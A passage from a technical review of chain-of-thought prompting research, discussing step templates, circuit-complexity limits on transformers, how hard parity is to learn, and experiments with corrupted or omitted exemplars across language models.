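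The example supports the claim that the template matters, but it doesn't fit the explanation that a poor template records the wrong part of the hidden state. "Yes, no, yes, yes, no" restates the list, so it contains everything needed to answer. The running count keeps less information, because five yes-or-no entries carry five bits, while a final count between 0 and 5 carries at most 2.6 and doesn't show which letters were a's. The yes-or-no template does harm because it leaves the calculation undone. Zhang, Cao and colleagues come close to this explanation in an appendix, where they blame some failures on templates containing subtasks, such as counting, that models struggle to do without written steps.

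Some of Zhang and Ding's other poor templates do leave information out. In cycle navigation, the model follows moves around a ring of five positions and reports where it ends up. Their example of incorrect supervision records the total number of forward moves at each step but omits the backward ones. The full list of moves is still in the prompt, so the model can look them up again. As before, though, it has to do a calculation all at once at the end.

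### What the two formulas leave out

Counting templates as C(*n*, *s*) assumes that the hidden state is a row of *n* separate bits and that each template copies out *s* of them. Useful records are rarely direct copies of stored bits. The word "odd" in the table, for example, is one bit of information, but it depends on every letter so far, and the model need not store it as any one bit. If each of the *s* recorded bits could be any function of the *n* bits, there would be 2 to the power *s* · 2ⁿ possible templates. With *n* = 20 and *s* = 5, that number has about 1.6 million digits. Many of these templates would amount to the same algorithm, though, so there would be fewer distinct algorithms than templates.

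The formula also gives odd results as steps get longer. The number of templates rises from 15,504 for steps of 5 bits to 184,756 for steps of 10, then falls to 15,504 for steps of 15 and to 1 for steps of 20, which record everything. The size of a search space also doesn't determine how hard the search is. If one template in three worked, a model choosing at random would soon find a good one, however many templates there were. Both papers call C(*n*, *s*) an estimate, and neither measures *n* or *s* for a real model, so the formula illustrates that there are many options but doesn't predict how often a model will choose badly.

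The answer-space ratio has a different problem. In the parity task, the two possible answers are "even" and "odd" and one is correct, so the ratio is one half whichever template the model uses. It depends on the template only if we read it as the share of the model's attempts that end in a correct answer, but that share is the accuracy the theory is meant to explain.

### What later steps can use besides the text

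A transformer can pass forward more than the tokens it writes. In the standard definition that Li and colleagues give, every layer combines hidden states from all earlier positions, so the computation at later tokens can use something the model worked out earlier but didn't write down. With the yes-or-no template, for example, nothing in the architecture prevents a model from keeping a partial tally in its hidden states while it writes the words. Both papers therefore overstate the contrast when they say that recurrent networks pass their hidden state forward while transformers pass on only the written tokens.

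This hidden route is limited in depth. A result that first appears at layer 10 can feed only layer 11 and above at later tokens. In a chain where each result depends on the one before, the model runs out of layers after a few dozen links at most. The lowest layers can use a result only after the model writes it as a token. The depth argument therefore still holds, but information that a step leaves out isn't necessarily lost.

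### Which tasks really need more depth

Zhang, Cao and colleagues state that all their tasks require a depth at least proportional to input length, which no transformer could reach without written steps. For several of the tasks, this claim conflicts with the class of problems to which the same papers assign transformers.

That class, called TC⁰, contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length. The gates can take any number of inputs and include majority gates, which test whether more than half of their inputs are 1. Because majority gates can count, parity is in TC⁰. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) describes a method from 1986 for computing it. For a, b, a, a, b, five gates test simultaneously whether there are at least one, two, three,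 four and five a's, which gives 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. The next layer alternately adds and subtracts these results. This gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the number of a's is odd. An input of 500 letters needs 500 gates in the first layer but no extra layers.

Sums modulo a constant work in much the same way, and Li and colleagues place them in TC⁰ too. A circuit can also sort a list in a fixed number of layers. It compares every pair of items at once, then places each item by counting how many should come before it. Duplicating a list, another of the tasks, is easier still, because each output letter is a copy of one input letter.

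The mistake may come from how Zhang, Cao and colleagues grade their tasks. They use the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks problems by the kind of memory a machine needs to solve them: a fixed amount for regular problems, a stack for context-free ones and more flexible storage for context-sensitive ones. It does not rank problems by the depth of computation they need. Duplicating a list is in their highest category but takes almost no depth. Tracking a series of permutations of five objects is a regular problem, the lowest category, but theorists widely believe that it lies outside TC⁰. The depth argument is much stronger for permutations than for the tasks these papers tested. It may also be stronger for chess, where moves rearrange pieces on a board.

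In a figure caption, Zhang and Ding assume that the transformer neither memorizes results nor reasons like a circuit. Parity then needs a step for every letter, because the only method left is to go through the list one letter at a time. But they are assuming what they need to show, since training can produce any method that the weights can express.

A different result from Li and colleagues offers better support. If the model's numbers have a fixed number of bits regardless of input length, a transformer without written steps can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class without majority gates. Parity is not in AC⁰, so under this assumption it requires written steps. A number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the input length doesn't help, but a number proportional to the length is enough for parity and every other regular problem. However, the theorem applies to lists of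 unlimited length. The longest parity lists that Zhang, Cao and colleagues used had 35 letters, and even 16-bit numbers can distinguish the 36 possible counts.

### Possible to compute, hard to learn

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) proved that transformers with "hard" attention, a simplified form that concentrates on individual positions instead of averaging over many, cannot compute parity. Real transformers average, and Chiang and Cholak used this to construct a two-layer transformer that computes parity for inputs of any length. The first layer finds the share of letters that are a's and uses it to mark the position whose number equals the count of a's. The second layer checks whether that position is odd or even. For a, b, a, a, b, the first layer marks position 3, so the answer is odd.

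The construction gave the right answer on every string tested, with lengths up to 1,000, but by a narrow margin. In its basic form, it assigns the correct answer for a string of about 100 symbols a probability within 0.005 percentage points of 50%. It also relies on a position code that depends on the total length of the string, which isn't available in advance to a model that processes the string from left to right. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) gives a construction that avoids this and other unrealistic features but needs two more layers, for a total of four. The paper also proves that no one-layer transformer can compute parity for all lengths. Language models typically have far more than four layers, so a lack of layers can't explain why parity is difficult for them.

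Training can fail to find a solution that a transformer is able to represent. Chiang and Cholak tried to train transformers with the same number of layers as their construction, and none of the settings they tried worked. When they started from the correct solution and slightly varied one important weight, the error rose and fell so rapidly that small adjustments would have had little chance of recovering the solution.

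Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, found a general reason why transformers have trouble learning some functions. They measured a function's sensitivity, which is the number of letters in the input that would each flip the answer if changed alone. Checking whether a list starts with an a has a sensitivity of 1. Checking whether most of its letters are a's has an average sensitivity that grows with the square root of the length. For parity, changing any letter flips the answer, so the sensitivity equals the full length. They proved that if a transformer computes a function this sensitive, tiny random changes to its weights will change many of its answers on long enough inputs. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, so it has trouble finding a solution when nearby weights give wrong answers.

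Their experiments agreed with the theory. As input length increased from 4 to 30, the trained models became steadily more fragile for parity but changed little for less sensitive functions. When a model instead wrote the parity of the first letter, then of the first two, and so on, it remained robust even at a length of about 300. Each step depends only on the previous result and one new letter. The proof covers only very long inputs and transformers in which every token can attend to every other, unlike left-to-right language models.

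Hahn and Rofin point out that earlier theories of what transformers can express correctly predicted that parity would be easy with written steps, but did not predict that it would be hard without them. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) accepts their explanation of why chain of thought helps with parity. Their explanation also accounts for the difference between the templates in the table. When the steps keep a running count or a running "even" or "odd", no step is very sensitive. When they record yes or no for each letter, each entry depends on only one letter, but the last step still has to compute parity over the full list.

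*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) gives an upper bound on a trained transformer's error on new inputs. For parity, the bound grows in proportion to the input length with chain of thought and exponentially without it. The actual error could grow far more slowly, so this doesn't prove that parity is exponentially hard to learn without written steps. The bound also assumes that training finds a solution at least as robust as a hand-built one in the paper. The learned solutions in the paper's experiments easily met this condition.

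Two other papers show that a model may need written steps to learn a calculation but not to do it afterwards. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) considers a hidden parity, in which only some letters count and the model has to discover which. A simplified one-layer transformer can learn this from written steps and then, after further training that removes the steps, answer without them. This is compatible with the one-layer impossibility proof, which requires the same weights to work for all lengths. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) splits parity into a tree of two-letter parities and gradually replaces the written steps with padding. A tree also requires much less depth than a running count, because combining letters in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, takes only three rounds for 5 letters and nine for 500.

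Whether a model cannot compute parity in one go or has merely never learned to, the practical solution for someone writing a prompt is a template whose steps are all easy. The reason for the failure does affect what to expect from future models, because better training would never remove a limit set by the number of layers. If the obstacle is learning, a later model with the same number of layers might manage without the template.

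### Which written steps make a task learnable

In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) come closest to a formal theory of good step templates, which they call "scratchpads" when referring to the intermediate steps themselves. Because they study small transformers trained from scratch, their results apply only indirectly to prompts for an already trained language model. They define a task's globality degree as the smallest number of input tokens one must look at together to learn anything useful about the answer. They conjecture that a transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing only if this number stays constant as the input grows.

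The measure assumes that the model already knows how often each token occurs, which is enough to determine the parity of a whole list. The measure therefore applies to parity over a selection of positions. If the parity depends on ten positions out of a hundred, any nine of them give no information about the answer, so the degree is 10. Abbe and colleagues add a scratchpad that records the running parity, where each entry combines the previous entry with one new input token. This lowers the degree to 2, however many positions count, and transformers learn the task easily.

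They got a similar result with a task about loops. The input is a list of links that form either one loop of 2*n* points or two separate loops of *n*, and the model must determine whether two given points are connected. Fewer than *n* links give no information about the answer. A 10-million-parameter model failed to learn the task within 100,000 training iterations once *n* reached 7. When the training examples included the path from one of the points, written out point by point, the degree fell to 3 and the model learned the task.

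Abbe and colleagues proved, under technical assumptions, that a transformer with a scratchpad but no training on what to put there still fails on a variant of the loop task. They conjecture that this holds generally. This proof is the strongest formal support for the idea that the content of the steps matters and not just their number, though it concerns training, not prompting. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) suggests that a person may not have to design the steps. It proposes a carefully ordered series of training inputs from which the model develops its own intermediate tokens. For parity, these tokens build up the result from the parities of longer and longer prefixes of the list.

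Even well-designed steps can be hard to train on. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) describes training a one-layer transformer to work out parity step by step. Training on the steps alone gave almost no signal about how to change the model's weights, so an extra term was added to the training objective that first pushed the model towards solving a simpler, related task.

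Steps that work on the training problems can also fail on longer ones. In the loop task, Abbe and colleagues trained a model on paths of 6 links, and it was perfect on those but failed on paths of 12. They then restricted the model to seeing only the question and the latest point at each step, not the rest of the path. With this "inductive" scratchpad, the model generalized to the longer paths. A version for parity, trained on up to 30 bits, worked on up to 50 or 55. In the loop task, both scratchpads recorded the same points in the same order, so what the model writes at each step doesn't fully determine which algorithm it learns.

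## The view that exemplars teach form rather than reasoning

An exemplar could teach a model a procedure to apply to the new problem, or it could merely show that the answer should come after a few short, relevant steps. On the second view, the model has already learned from its training data how to solve such problems, and the exemplar only gets it to write the solution out. The main evidence for this view is that models from 2022 to 2024 often did nearly as well when the reasoning in their exemplars was wrong as when it was right.

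The view that exemplars teach form rather than reasoning doesn't imply that models can't reason. Some sceptics go further, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) describes language models as "sophisticated simulators of reasoning-like text". The experiments with faulty exemplars give this stronger claim little support, because models that saw bad reasoning in the prompt often wrote sound reasoning themselves.

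### Corrupting one part of the exemplar at a time

*Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) divides an exemplar's written reasoning, or rationale, into two components. "Bridging objects" are the items that lead from the question to the answer, such as numbers and equations in arithmetic or names in factual questions. "Language templates" are the words around those items in a particular solution, unlike a step template, which is a pattern for what each step should record.

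They lightly edited Wei and colleagues' eight arithmetic exemplars and then damaged them in three ways. They made the reasoning invalid by rewriting the steps by hand so that the answer no longer followed from them. They removed relevance by replacing the numbers with random ones, taking the wording from another problem, or both. They removed coherence by shuffling the numbers, the wording or both, so that a step could come before the one it relied on.

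In one exemplar, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The table gives shortened versions of the valid and invalid reasoning.

| Part of the exemplar | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from the question | Leah had 32, her sister 42. | Leah had 32, her sister 42. |
| First derived step | Together they had 32 + 42 = 74. | Her sister had 42 − 32 = 10 more. |
| Second derived step | They ate 35, leaving 74 − 35 = 39. | They ate 35. As 10 + 35 = 45, this left 45 − 6 = 39. |
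| Answer | 39 | 39 |

With irrelevant wording, the same exemplar keeps all its numbers but is about Patricia, who wants to donate some of her hair.

Wang and colleagues tested every version on 800 GSM8K problems with four models from 2022. Two were OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and an improved version of it, text-davinci-003. The others were Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM trained on written solutions to arithmetic and factual questions.

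| Exemplars (GSM8K accuracy in %) | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | PaLM | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | 15.4 | 15.2 | 15.0 | 21.8 |
| Intact reasoning | 48.5 | 54.5 | 37.0 | 63.8 |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5 | 51.5 | 31.8 | 64.4 |
| Numbers out of order | 35.8 | 50.4 | 33.5 | 65.8 |
| Wording out of order | 25.8 | 41.9 | 21.9 | 63.9 |
| Both out of order | 23.1 | 31.0 | 24.1 | 64.2 |
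| Irrelevant numbers | 27.5 | 47.2 | 21.2 | 64.6 |
| Irrelevant wording | 32.8 | 51.8 | 20.4 | 64.9 |
| Both irrelevant | 11.0 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 64.5 |

With invalid reasoning in the exemplars, text-davinci-002 kept 81% of its score. Wang and colleagues emphasize such percentages, but the model already scored 15.4% with no reasoning in the exemplars. Intact reasoning raised that by 33 points, and the model kept 24 of them, or 73%, when the reasoning was invalid. PaLM kept 76% of its gain. Chance can't explain the loss in text-davinci-002. Of the 196 problems it solved with only one of the two sets of exemplars, it solved 134 with the valid set and 62 with the invalid one.

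The best evidence for this view is text-davinci-002's outputs when the exemplars contained invalid reasoning. Nearly all its correct answers followed from sound steps, and its wrong answers contained the same kinds of mistakes as with valid exemplars. If the model had been learning a procedure from the prompt, it should have imitated the invalid reasoning.

Irrelevant or disordered exemplars usually lowered accuracy more. When neither the numbers nor the wording matched the question, every model except Flan-PaLM did about as well as it did without any reasoning, or worse. Wang and colleagues read 20 of text-davinci-002's outputs in this condition, and 15 were about something other than the question, with recurring topics such as cats and dogs. Irrelevant numbers also changed the exemplars' answers (Leah's became 21), so some of the drop may come from the mismatch between question and answer.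 But irrelevant wording left the answers correct and still lowered the accuracy of text-davinci-002 and PaLM by about 16 points each.

The invalid exemplars are also less flawed than their name suggests. Every equation in them is arithmetically correct, and seven of the eight end with the right answer. (The eighth leaves Michael with 37 golf balls when he should have 33.) The steps still combine numbers in an equation, and later steps usually build on the result. Wang and colleagues changed the exemplars' operations but left much of the step template in place, so their result is compatible with the view that the template matters. Shuffling disrupts the template much more. It also reduced accuracy more than the invalid exemplars did in every model except Flan-PaLM, although shuffling only the numbers reduced PaLM's accuracy slightly less.

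They ran the same tests on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that require combining several facts. When the exemplars contained invalid reasoning, text-davinci-002's score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 45.2 to 39.4. The two sets of exemplars led to different outcomes on only 20 questions, and the model did better with the valid set on 14 of them, so chance could explain this drop.

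### Wrong equations and invalid logic

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, divided exemplars into symbols (numbers, names or dates), patterns (equations or a fixed sentence structure) and the remaining text. They changed one of these at a time and mainly tested PaLM-62B, a smaller version of PaLM. Besides GSM8K, they used a task in which the model judges whether a sentence about sports is plausible, such as one about a basketball player being perfect from the line. The reasoning in those exemplars gives the player's sport and the activity's sport, and the sentence is plausible if the two match.

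| Exemplars (PaLM-62B, accuracy in %) | GSM8K | Sports |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 10.1 | 71.1 |
| Intact reasoning | 27.4 | 93.7 |
| Placeholders instead of numbers or activities | 25.7 | 92.1 |
| Wrong patterns | 24.4 | 46.0 |
| No patterns | 21.5 | 79.0 |
| Patterns without the other text | 10.0 | 74.1 |

The math results fit the view that exemplars teach form. Using false equations such as 5 + 3 = 7 in the exemplars lowered accuracy by only 3 points, and exemplars with Greek letters in place of numbers did almost as well as the originals. But exemplars with only the equations did no better than exemplars without reasoning, so the words around the equations contributed a lot.

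The sports results are much harder to reconcile with this view. When the exemplars assigned an activity to the wrong sport, accuracy fell to 46%, far below the 71% without any reasoning. If PaLM had taken only the form from the exemplars, false facts should have been harmless here too. In this task, the false facts also break the rule that connects the reasoning to the answer, because the reasoning may now name two different sports and still end in "yes". PaLM may have picked up some of this faulty rule, which would explain why it did slightly worse than guessing.

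Wang and colleagues objected that most of Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh's altered exemplars weren't wrong, because the questions had changed along with the reasoning. The placeholder results therefore show that the particular numbers matter little, but not whether valid reasoning matters.

Others had objected that the tasks in the early studies were too few and too easy. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues responded in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) by testing invalid exemplars on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which earlier models had scored below the average human rater. They gave Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on code, three exemplars per task, in which they had made the reasoning invalid but kept the correct answers. In one exemplar, tomorrow is November 12, 2019, and the question is what the date was a year ago. The reasoning concludes that today is November 12, 2018,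 but the answer given is still the correct one, November 11, 2018.

On average, Codex did best with valid exemplars, slightly worse with invalid ones, and worst with no reasoning, though the order varied between tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues also found mistakes in at least three of the published prompts they started from, and the original authors confirmed the mistakes. One prompt gave the product of −61 and −3 as 123 instead of 183.

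They exaggerate when they describe the reasoning in their exemplars as completely illogical. The invalid exemplar for true-or-false expressions still begins with the correct order of operations and simplifies the expression a little at a time, so it keeps much of the useful guidance, as the exemplars in Wang and colleagues' test did.

### Fixed templates with blanks to fill

In *Parrot Mind*, Yang, Meng and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation of why form might be enough. They divide the tokens of a written solution into template tokens, which are the same for every problem of a type, and content tokens, which vary. For example, if the task is to join the last letters of several words, the phrase "the last letter of" is part of the template, and the words and letters are content. In their formal definition, a template token depends only on the template tokens before it, so changing the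 content doesn't change the template.

If solutions consist of templates with blanks, a model only has to learn the templates and how to pick the right item for each blank. A vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows 10²⁰ sequences of just five tokens, more than any model could learn separately, so learning templates would be far easier. An exemplar would then only need to cue a template the model has already learned.

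To test the theory, they replaced the words and letters in solutions to the last-letter task and measured how much each model's next-token predictions changed. The predictions should change little when the next token belongs to the template and a lot when it belongs to the content. Llama-2-70b, a 2023 model, separated the two kinds of token almost perfectly and solved 28.4% of the problems. OPT-30b, an older model, separated them just as reliably, although with a smaller difference in how much its predictions changed, and solved none. Solving the problems evidently takes more than the ability to tell template from content.

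The theory also doesn't clearly separate form from procedure. In a problem about someone's age "in 10 years", that phrase indicates that the solver should add. Yang, Meng and colleagues count such words as part of the template because replacing them would change the calculation. But deciding to add is the main reasoning step in the problem. A template in this sense includes much of the procedure, so a model that learns it from an exemplar learns more than the form of an answer.

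Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *How Chain-of-Thought Works?*, looked for signs of imitation in the outputs of six Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models from 2024. Words for time and actions tended to come from the exemplars, while numbers in arithmetic solutions came more often from the question. They also counted how often an output followed a standard structure, in which an operation turns the given items into a new one and a closing statement gives the answer. They ran GSM8K with its usual exemplars and with exemplars borrowed from other tasks. The correlation between this count and accuracy ranged from 0.75 to 0.92 across five models and was statistically significant in four of them.

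The correlation doesn't establish their conclusion that adherence to this structure is a key factor behind the gains from chain of thought, because the exemplars affect both adherence and accuracy. Exemplars borrowed from the sports task contain no arithmetic, so they could lead a model to write fewer equations and also to misunderstand what the problem requires. Accuracy would then fall along with adherence even if adherence had no effect of its own. The two measures also overlap, because a solution that combines two numbers into a third both follows the structure and does part of the calculation.

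The correlations also rest on few data points. One model's correlation of 0.75 was not significant, but it would have been with eight prompts, so it can have been based on at most seven. A stronger test would change only the structure and hold everything else constant. Wang and colleagues came closer to this by shuffling the steps of an exemplar.

### Wrong content and broken order in training data

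Researchers also often cite an experiment that used fine-tuning rather than prompting. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 2024 model, on 4,618 long math solutions written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. They damaged the solutions in various ways, trained a separate copy of the model on each version, and tested the copies on four sets of math problems without putting the solutions in the prompt.

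| Training solutions | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7 |
| Correct solutions | 66.3 |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with ones from other solutions | 44.5 |

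Errors within the steps did much less harm than breaking the connections between them. Training on shuffled steps removed the whole benefit, even though each step was still about the right problem. The model had learned the broken form, and it began over 92% of its responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. The training data with deleted steps still included the short, correct explanation that followed the reasoning.

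The drop to 2.7% shows that the content still mattered. Solutions with wrong final answers may also contain mostly correct steps. Across thousands of training solutions, the correct parts have consistent patterns that a model can learn, while random errors do not. Eight exemplars in a prompt are too few for such errors to average out, so a model that tolerates errors in its training data may not tolerate them in a prompt.

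*Shape of Thought* (2025) suggests another reason why flawed training data can work. Training a small model, Gemma-2B, on model-written solutions that ended in wrong answers could help it more than training it on correct solutions written by people. The model-written text was closer to what Gemma-2B would have written. Before training, Gemma-2B's prediction error was between 0.55 and 0.59 on that text and 0.86 on the human solutions. Familiar wording, as well as intact structure, may have made up for the mistakes.

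### Problems larger than the exemplars

If exemplars teach a procedure, models should be able to apply it to larger problems of the same kind. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested this with Blocksworld, a planning task in which the solver moves blocks one at a time to reach a given arrangement. In the simplest version, all the blocks start on the table and must form one stack, so the solver only has to find the bottom block and add the others in order. The exemplars showed how to build stacks of 2 or 3 blocks, and the test problems required stacks of 3 to 20.

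They compared exemplars that ranged from general to narrow. The most general kind justified every move in a way that would work for any planning problem. The next demonstrated an algorithm that solves any Blocksworld problem by putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks. The narrowest covered only problems that start with all the blocks on the table. The table shows the results on 261 problems of that last type.

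| Prompt (accuracy in %) | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| Exemplars for any planning problem | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| Exemplars for any Blocksworld problem | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Exemplars for single stacks only | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

The models' accuracy dropped sharply as the stacks grew taller, whichever exemplars were in the prompt, even though the procedure stayed the same. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the models were matching patterns and had not learned a general algorithm. Exemplars written for any Blocksworld problem raised GPT-4's accuracy from 4% to 51%, and Claude 3 Opus did significantly better with them than with the narrower ones. These results don't support the paper's claim that only the narrowest exemplars gave anything near the full improvement.

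Their results for GPT-4-Turbo on simpler tasks were also mixed. When asked to join the last letter of each word in a list, the model scored 51.1% with correct exemplars, 48.2% with incorrect ones and 52.5% with only a trigger phrase. On longer lists, exemplars helped it use the right letters, but not in the right order or number. This fits the view that exemplars teach form. But on coin flips, accuracy with Wei and colleagues' exemplars stayed above 90% until the problems reached 31 steps, so the model extended at least one simple procedure to much longer problems.

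A third task was to simplify long arithmetic expressions in which every intermediate result was a single digit. There are 118 possible single-step calculations, and GPT-4-Turbo got all of them right when given each one separately, but it failed on long expressions. Since the model could do each calculation, Stechly and colleagues infer that it had not learned the algorithm. But simplifying a long expression also requires finding the right brackets and copying the rest correctly, so the model could have learned the algorithm and still made errors in carrying it out.

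Stating the rules directly may not solve the problem either. In *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026), the prompt explained, with formulas, how to replace logical statements with equivalent ones. The models still often changed their answers when a problem appeared in an equivalent form, and the explanation brought only small, inconsistent improvements.

### Tests in which the exemplars matter

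The faulty exemplars may have done so little damage because the benchmarks were familiar. Flan-PaLM, which had been trained on written arithmetic solutions, scored about 64% with every set of exemplars that contained reasoning, including the set about different problems. If a model already knows how to solve school word problems, exemplars can do little to help or harm its accuracy. Wang and colleagues make the same point. They explicitly leave open whether models can learn to reason from a prompt, and recommend testing them on tasks for which they have less prior knowledge.

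An unfamiliar rule provides such a test. Stechly and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to join the first letter of the first word in a list, the second letter of the second word, and so on. Its accuracy was 1.8% without exemplars and 26.0% with them. Part of this gain may come from writing out steps, since the study did not compare exemplars with a trigger phrase. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) includes exemplars for arithmetic in base 9, where 5 + 5 = 11. Ordinary arithmetic gives the wrong answer there, so whether the exemplars are correct should matter more.

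Models might also benefit from seeing valid and invalid reasoning side by side. In *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo four exemplars, each with a correct explanation and one labeled as wrong. They made the wrong explanations by shuffling the numbers or names in the correct ones. Accuracy rose from 69.2% to 79.0% on 500 GSM8K problems and from 40.8% to 56.8% on Bamboogle. In a preliminary test, they tried five ways of corrupting the explanations, and adding any of the five types led to higher accuracy than ordinary exemplars alone.

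These gains suggest that the model can use the difference between good and bad reasoning, but a contrastive prompt also contains twice as many explanations, and the extra text could help for other reasons. Swapping the labels would be a more direct test, because the benefit should disappear or reverse if it comes from that difference. The ordinary exemplars were also a weak baseline. On three of the seven datasets, the model did worse with them than with exemplars that contained no reasoning. On StrategyQA, the reported gain of 10.4 points falls to 6.8 when the comparison is with plain questions and answers.

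Exemplars with bad reasoning may also work because their final answers are correct. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) had models read a finished solution to a GSM8K problem and then answer the same problem. Corrupting the last third of the solution lowered Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 points if the solution ended with an explicit answer, but by only 4 points if Garcia had removed that line. When correct reasoning ended in a wrong answer, models with 3 to 7 billion parameters usually repeated the wrong answer, while Qwen 2.5-32B did so only about 1% of the time. Garcia's models read solutions to the question they had to answer, whereas exemplars solve other questions. But the invalid exemplars in Schaeffer and colleagues' study all ended with the right answer, as did most of the arithmetic ones in Wang and colleagues', and small models may have relied on those answers.

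A model may safely ignore a bad step in an exemplar about a different problem, but it builds on the steps in its own solution. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), starting a reasoning model's solution with an incorrect first step typically lowered accuracy by 3.7% to 11.4%, although the largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, was unaffected.

The distinction between form and reasoning does not fit some cases where an exemplar closely resembles the new question. *From Harm to Help* (2025) found that reasoning models sometimes treated two similarly worded problems as the same and copied intermediate steps, or even the conclusion, from the exemplar. They could also fail to apply a useful idea from the exemplar. A model that copies in this way takes more than form, but it takes the content of one solution rather than a procedure that would work for both problems.

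## The view that capable models do better without a supplied template

Developers now train models on many written solutions, and most models reason in steps without being asked. A third view of what prompts do holds that these models have already learned good step templates, so a supplied template adds little and can lower accuracy by leading the model away from a method it handles better. The evidence comes mostly from tests that compare performance on math problems with and without exemplars.

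### When exemplars stopped helping

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2024 on GSM8K and on the competition problems of MATH. The models were the Qwen2.5 series (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion), two Gemma 2 models and Ministral-8B. It also tested two weaker models from 2023, Llama 2 7B and Qwen-7B, for comparison. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, so even the prompts without exemplars contained a trigger phrase.

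Prompts with exemplars initially scored higher on GSM8K, but the testing software, OpenCompass, marked answers by taking the last number in the output, which wasn't always the model's boxed answer. In one case, the model correctly boxed 6 and the software took 12 as its answer. When Cheng and colleagues changed the marking to use the boxed answer, the scores without exemplars rose above all the others. However, they corrected only the scores without exemplars in that comparison. Their later comparisons are more reliable because they use the corrected marking for every prompt.

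They also replaced parts of the exemplars with "xxx", first the questions, then the reasoning as well, and finally the closing phrase "So the answer is". Accuracy fell at each stage. These runs used the old scoring method, so the drop mostly shows that intact exemplars had taught the models to end their answers in a format the scoring software could read.

With the corrected marking, they compared seven ways of choosing eight exemplars, including random choice, similarity to the question and the number of steps. Accuracy was usually about the same as or lower than without exemplars, and on MATH it was almost always lower. The few gains on GSM8K were as small as 0.2 points, about three problems.

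Exemplars clearly helped Llama 3.2 1B and the two 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, but Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B did best without them. Since the 2024 Qwen model didn't need exemplars and the larger 2023 models did, training seems to matter more here than size. This would also reconcile the new results with the gains that Fu and colleagues found in 2022.

*TEMPER* (2026) includes a similar comparison for twelve open models, including Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. Their average accuracy on GSM8K was 74.9% with eight exemplars and 80.9% with only a trigger phrase. The paper suggests that the simple exemplars restricted how the models reasoned.

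### Whether strong models ignore exemplars

Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models largely ignore exemplars. To check whether the standard exemplars were too simple, they replaced the solutions with ones written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max. The new exemplars generally worked better than the standard ones but little or no better than using no exemplars. The Qwen2.5 models also didn't imitate R1's self-checking.

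They then damaged the solutions in the exemplars by replacing half the tokens with "XXX", shuffling all the words or replacing every word. In most cases, accuracy barely changed. In 2022, shuffling the wording had nearly halved text-davinci-002's accuracy on GSM8K. The questions and instructions in the damaged exemplars were still intact, but the newer models evidently relied much less on the solutions.

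Their third test looked at attention weights, which measure how strongly the computation at one token draws on each earlier token. In Qwen2.5-7B, the weights on the exemplars were low, but this is only weak evidence that the model ignored them. Exemplars can contain hundreds of tokens, so many small weights may add up. By the later layers, the hidden states of other tokens may also already contain information from the exemplars.

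Another of their results contradicts the idea that models ignore exemplars. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B made almost the same number of errors with eight exemplars as with none, but often on different problems. It got 91 problems wrong both times, another 92 wrong only without exemplars, and another 91 wrong only with them. The exemplars therefore changed the outcome on 183 of 1,319 problems, or 14%. The model used greedy decoding, so sampling noise did not cause these changes.

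### Guidance and distraction

Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, argue that exemplars do affect strong models, often for the worse. Their paper appeared in August 2026, but they tested three models from 2024: Mathstral-7B, which specializes in math, and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They drew 1 to 16 exemplars at random from GSM8K's training problems and averaged each score over ten runs.

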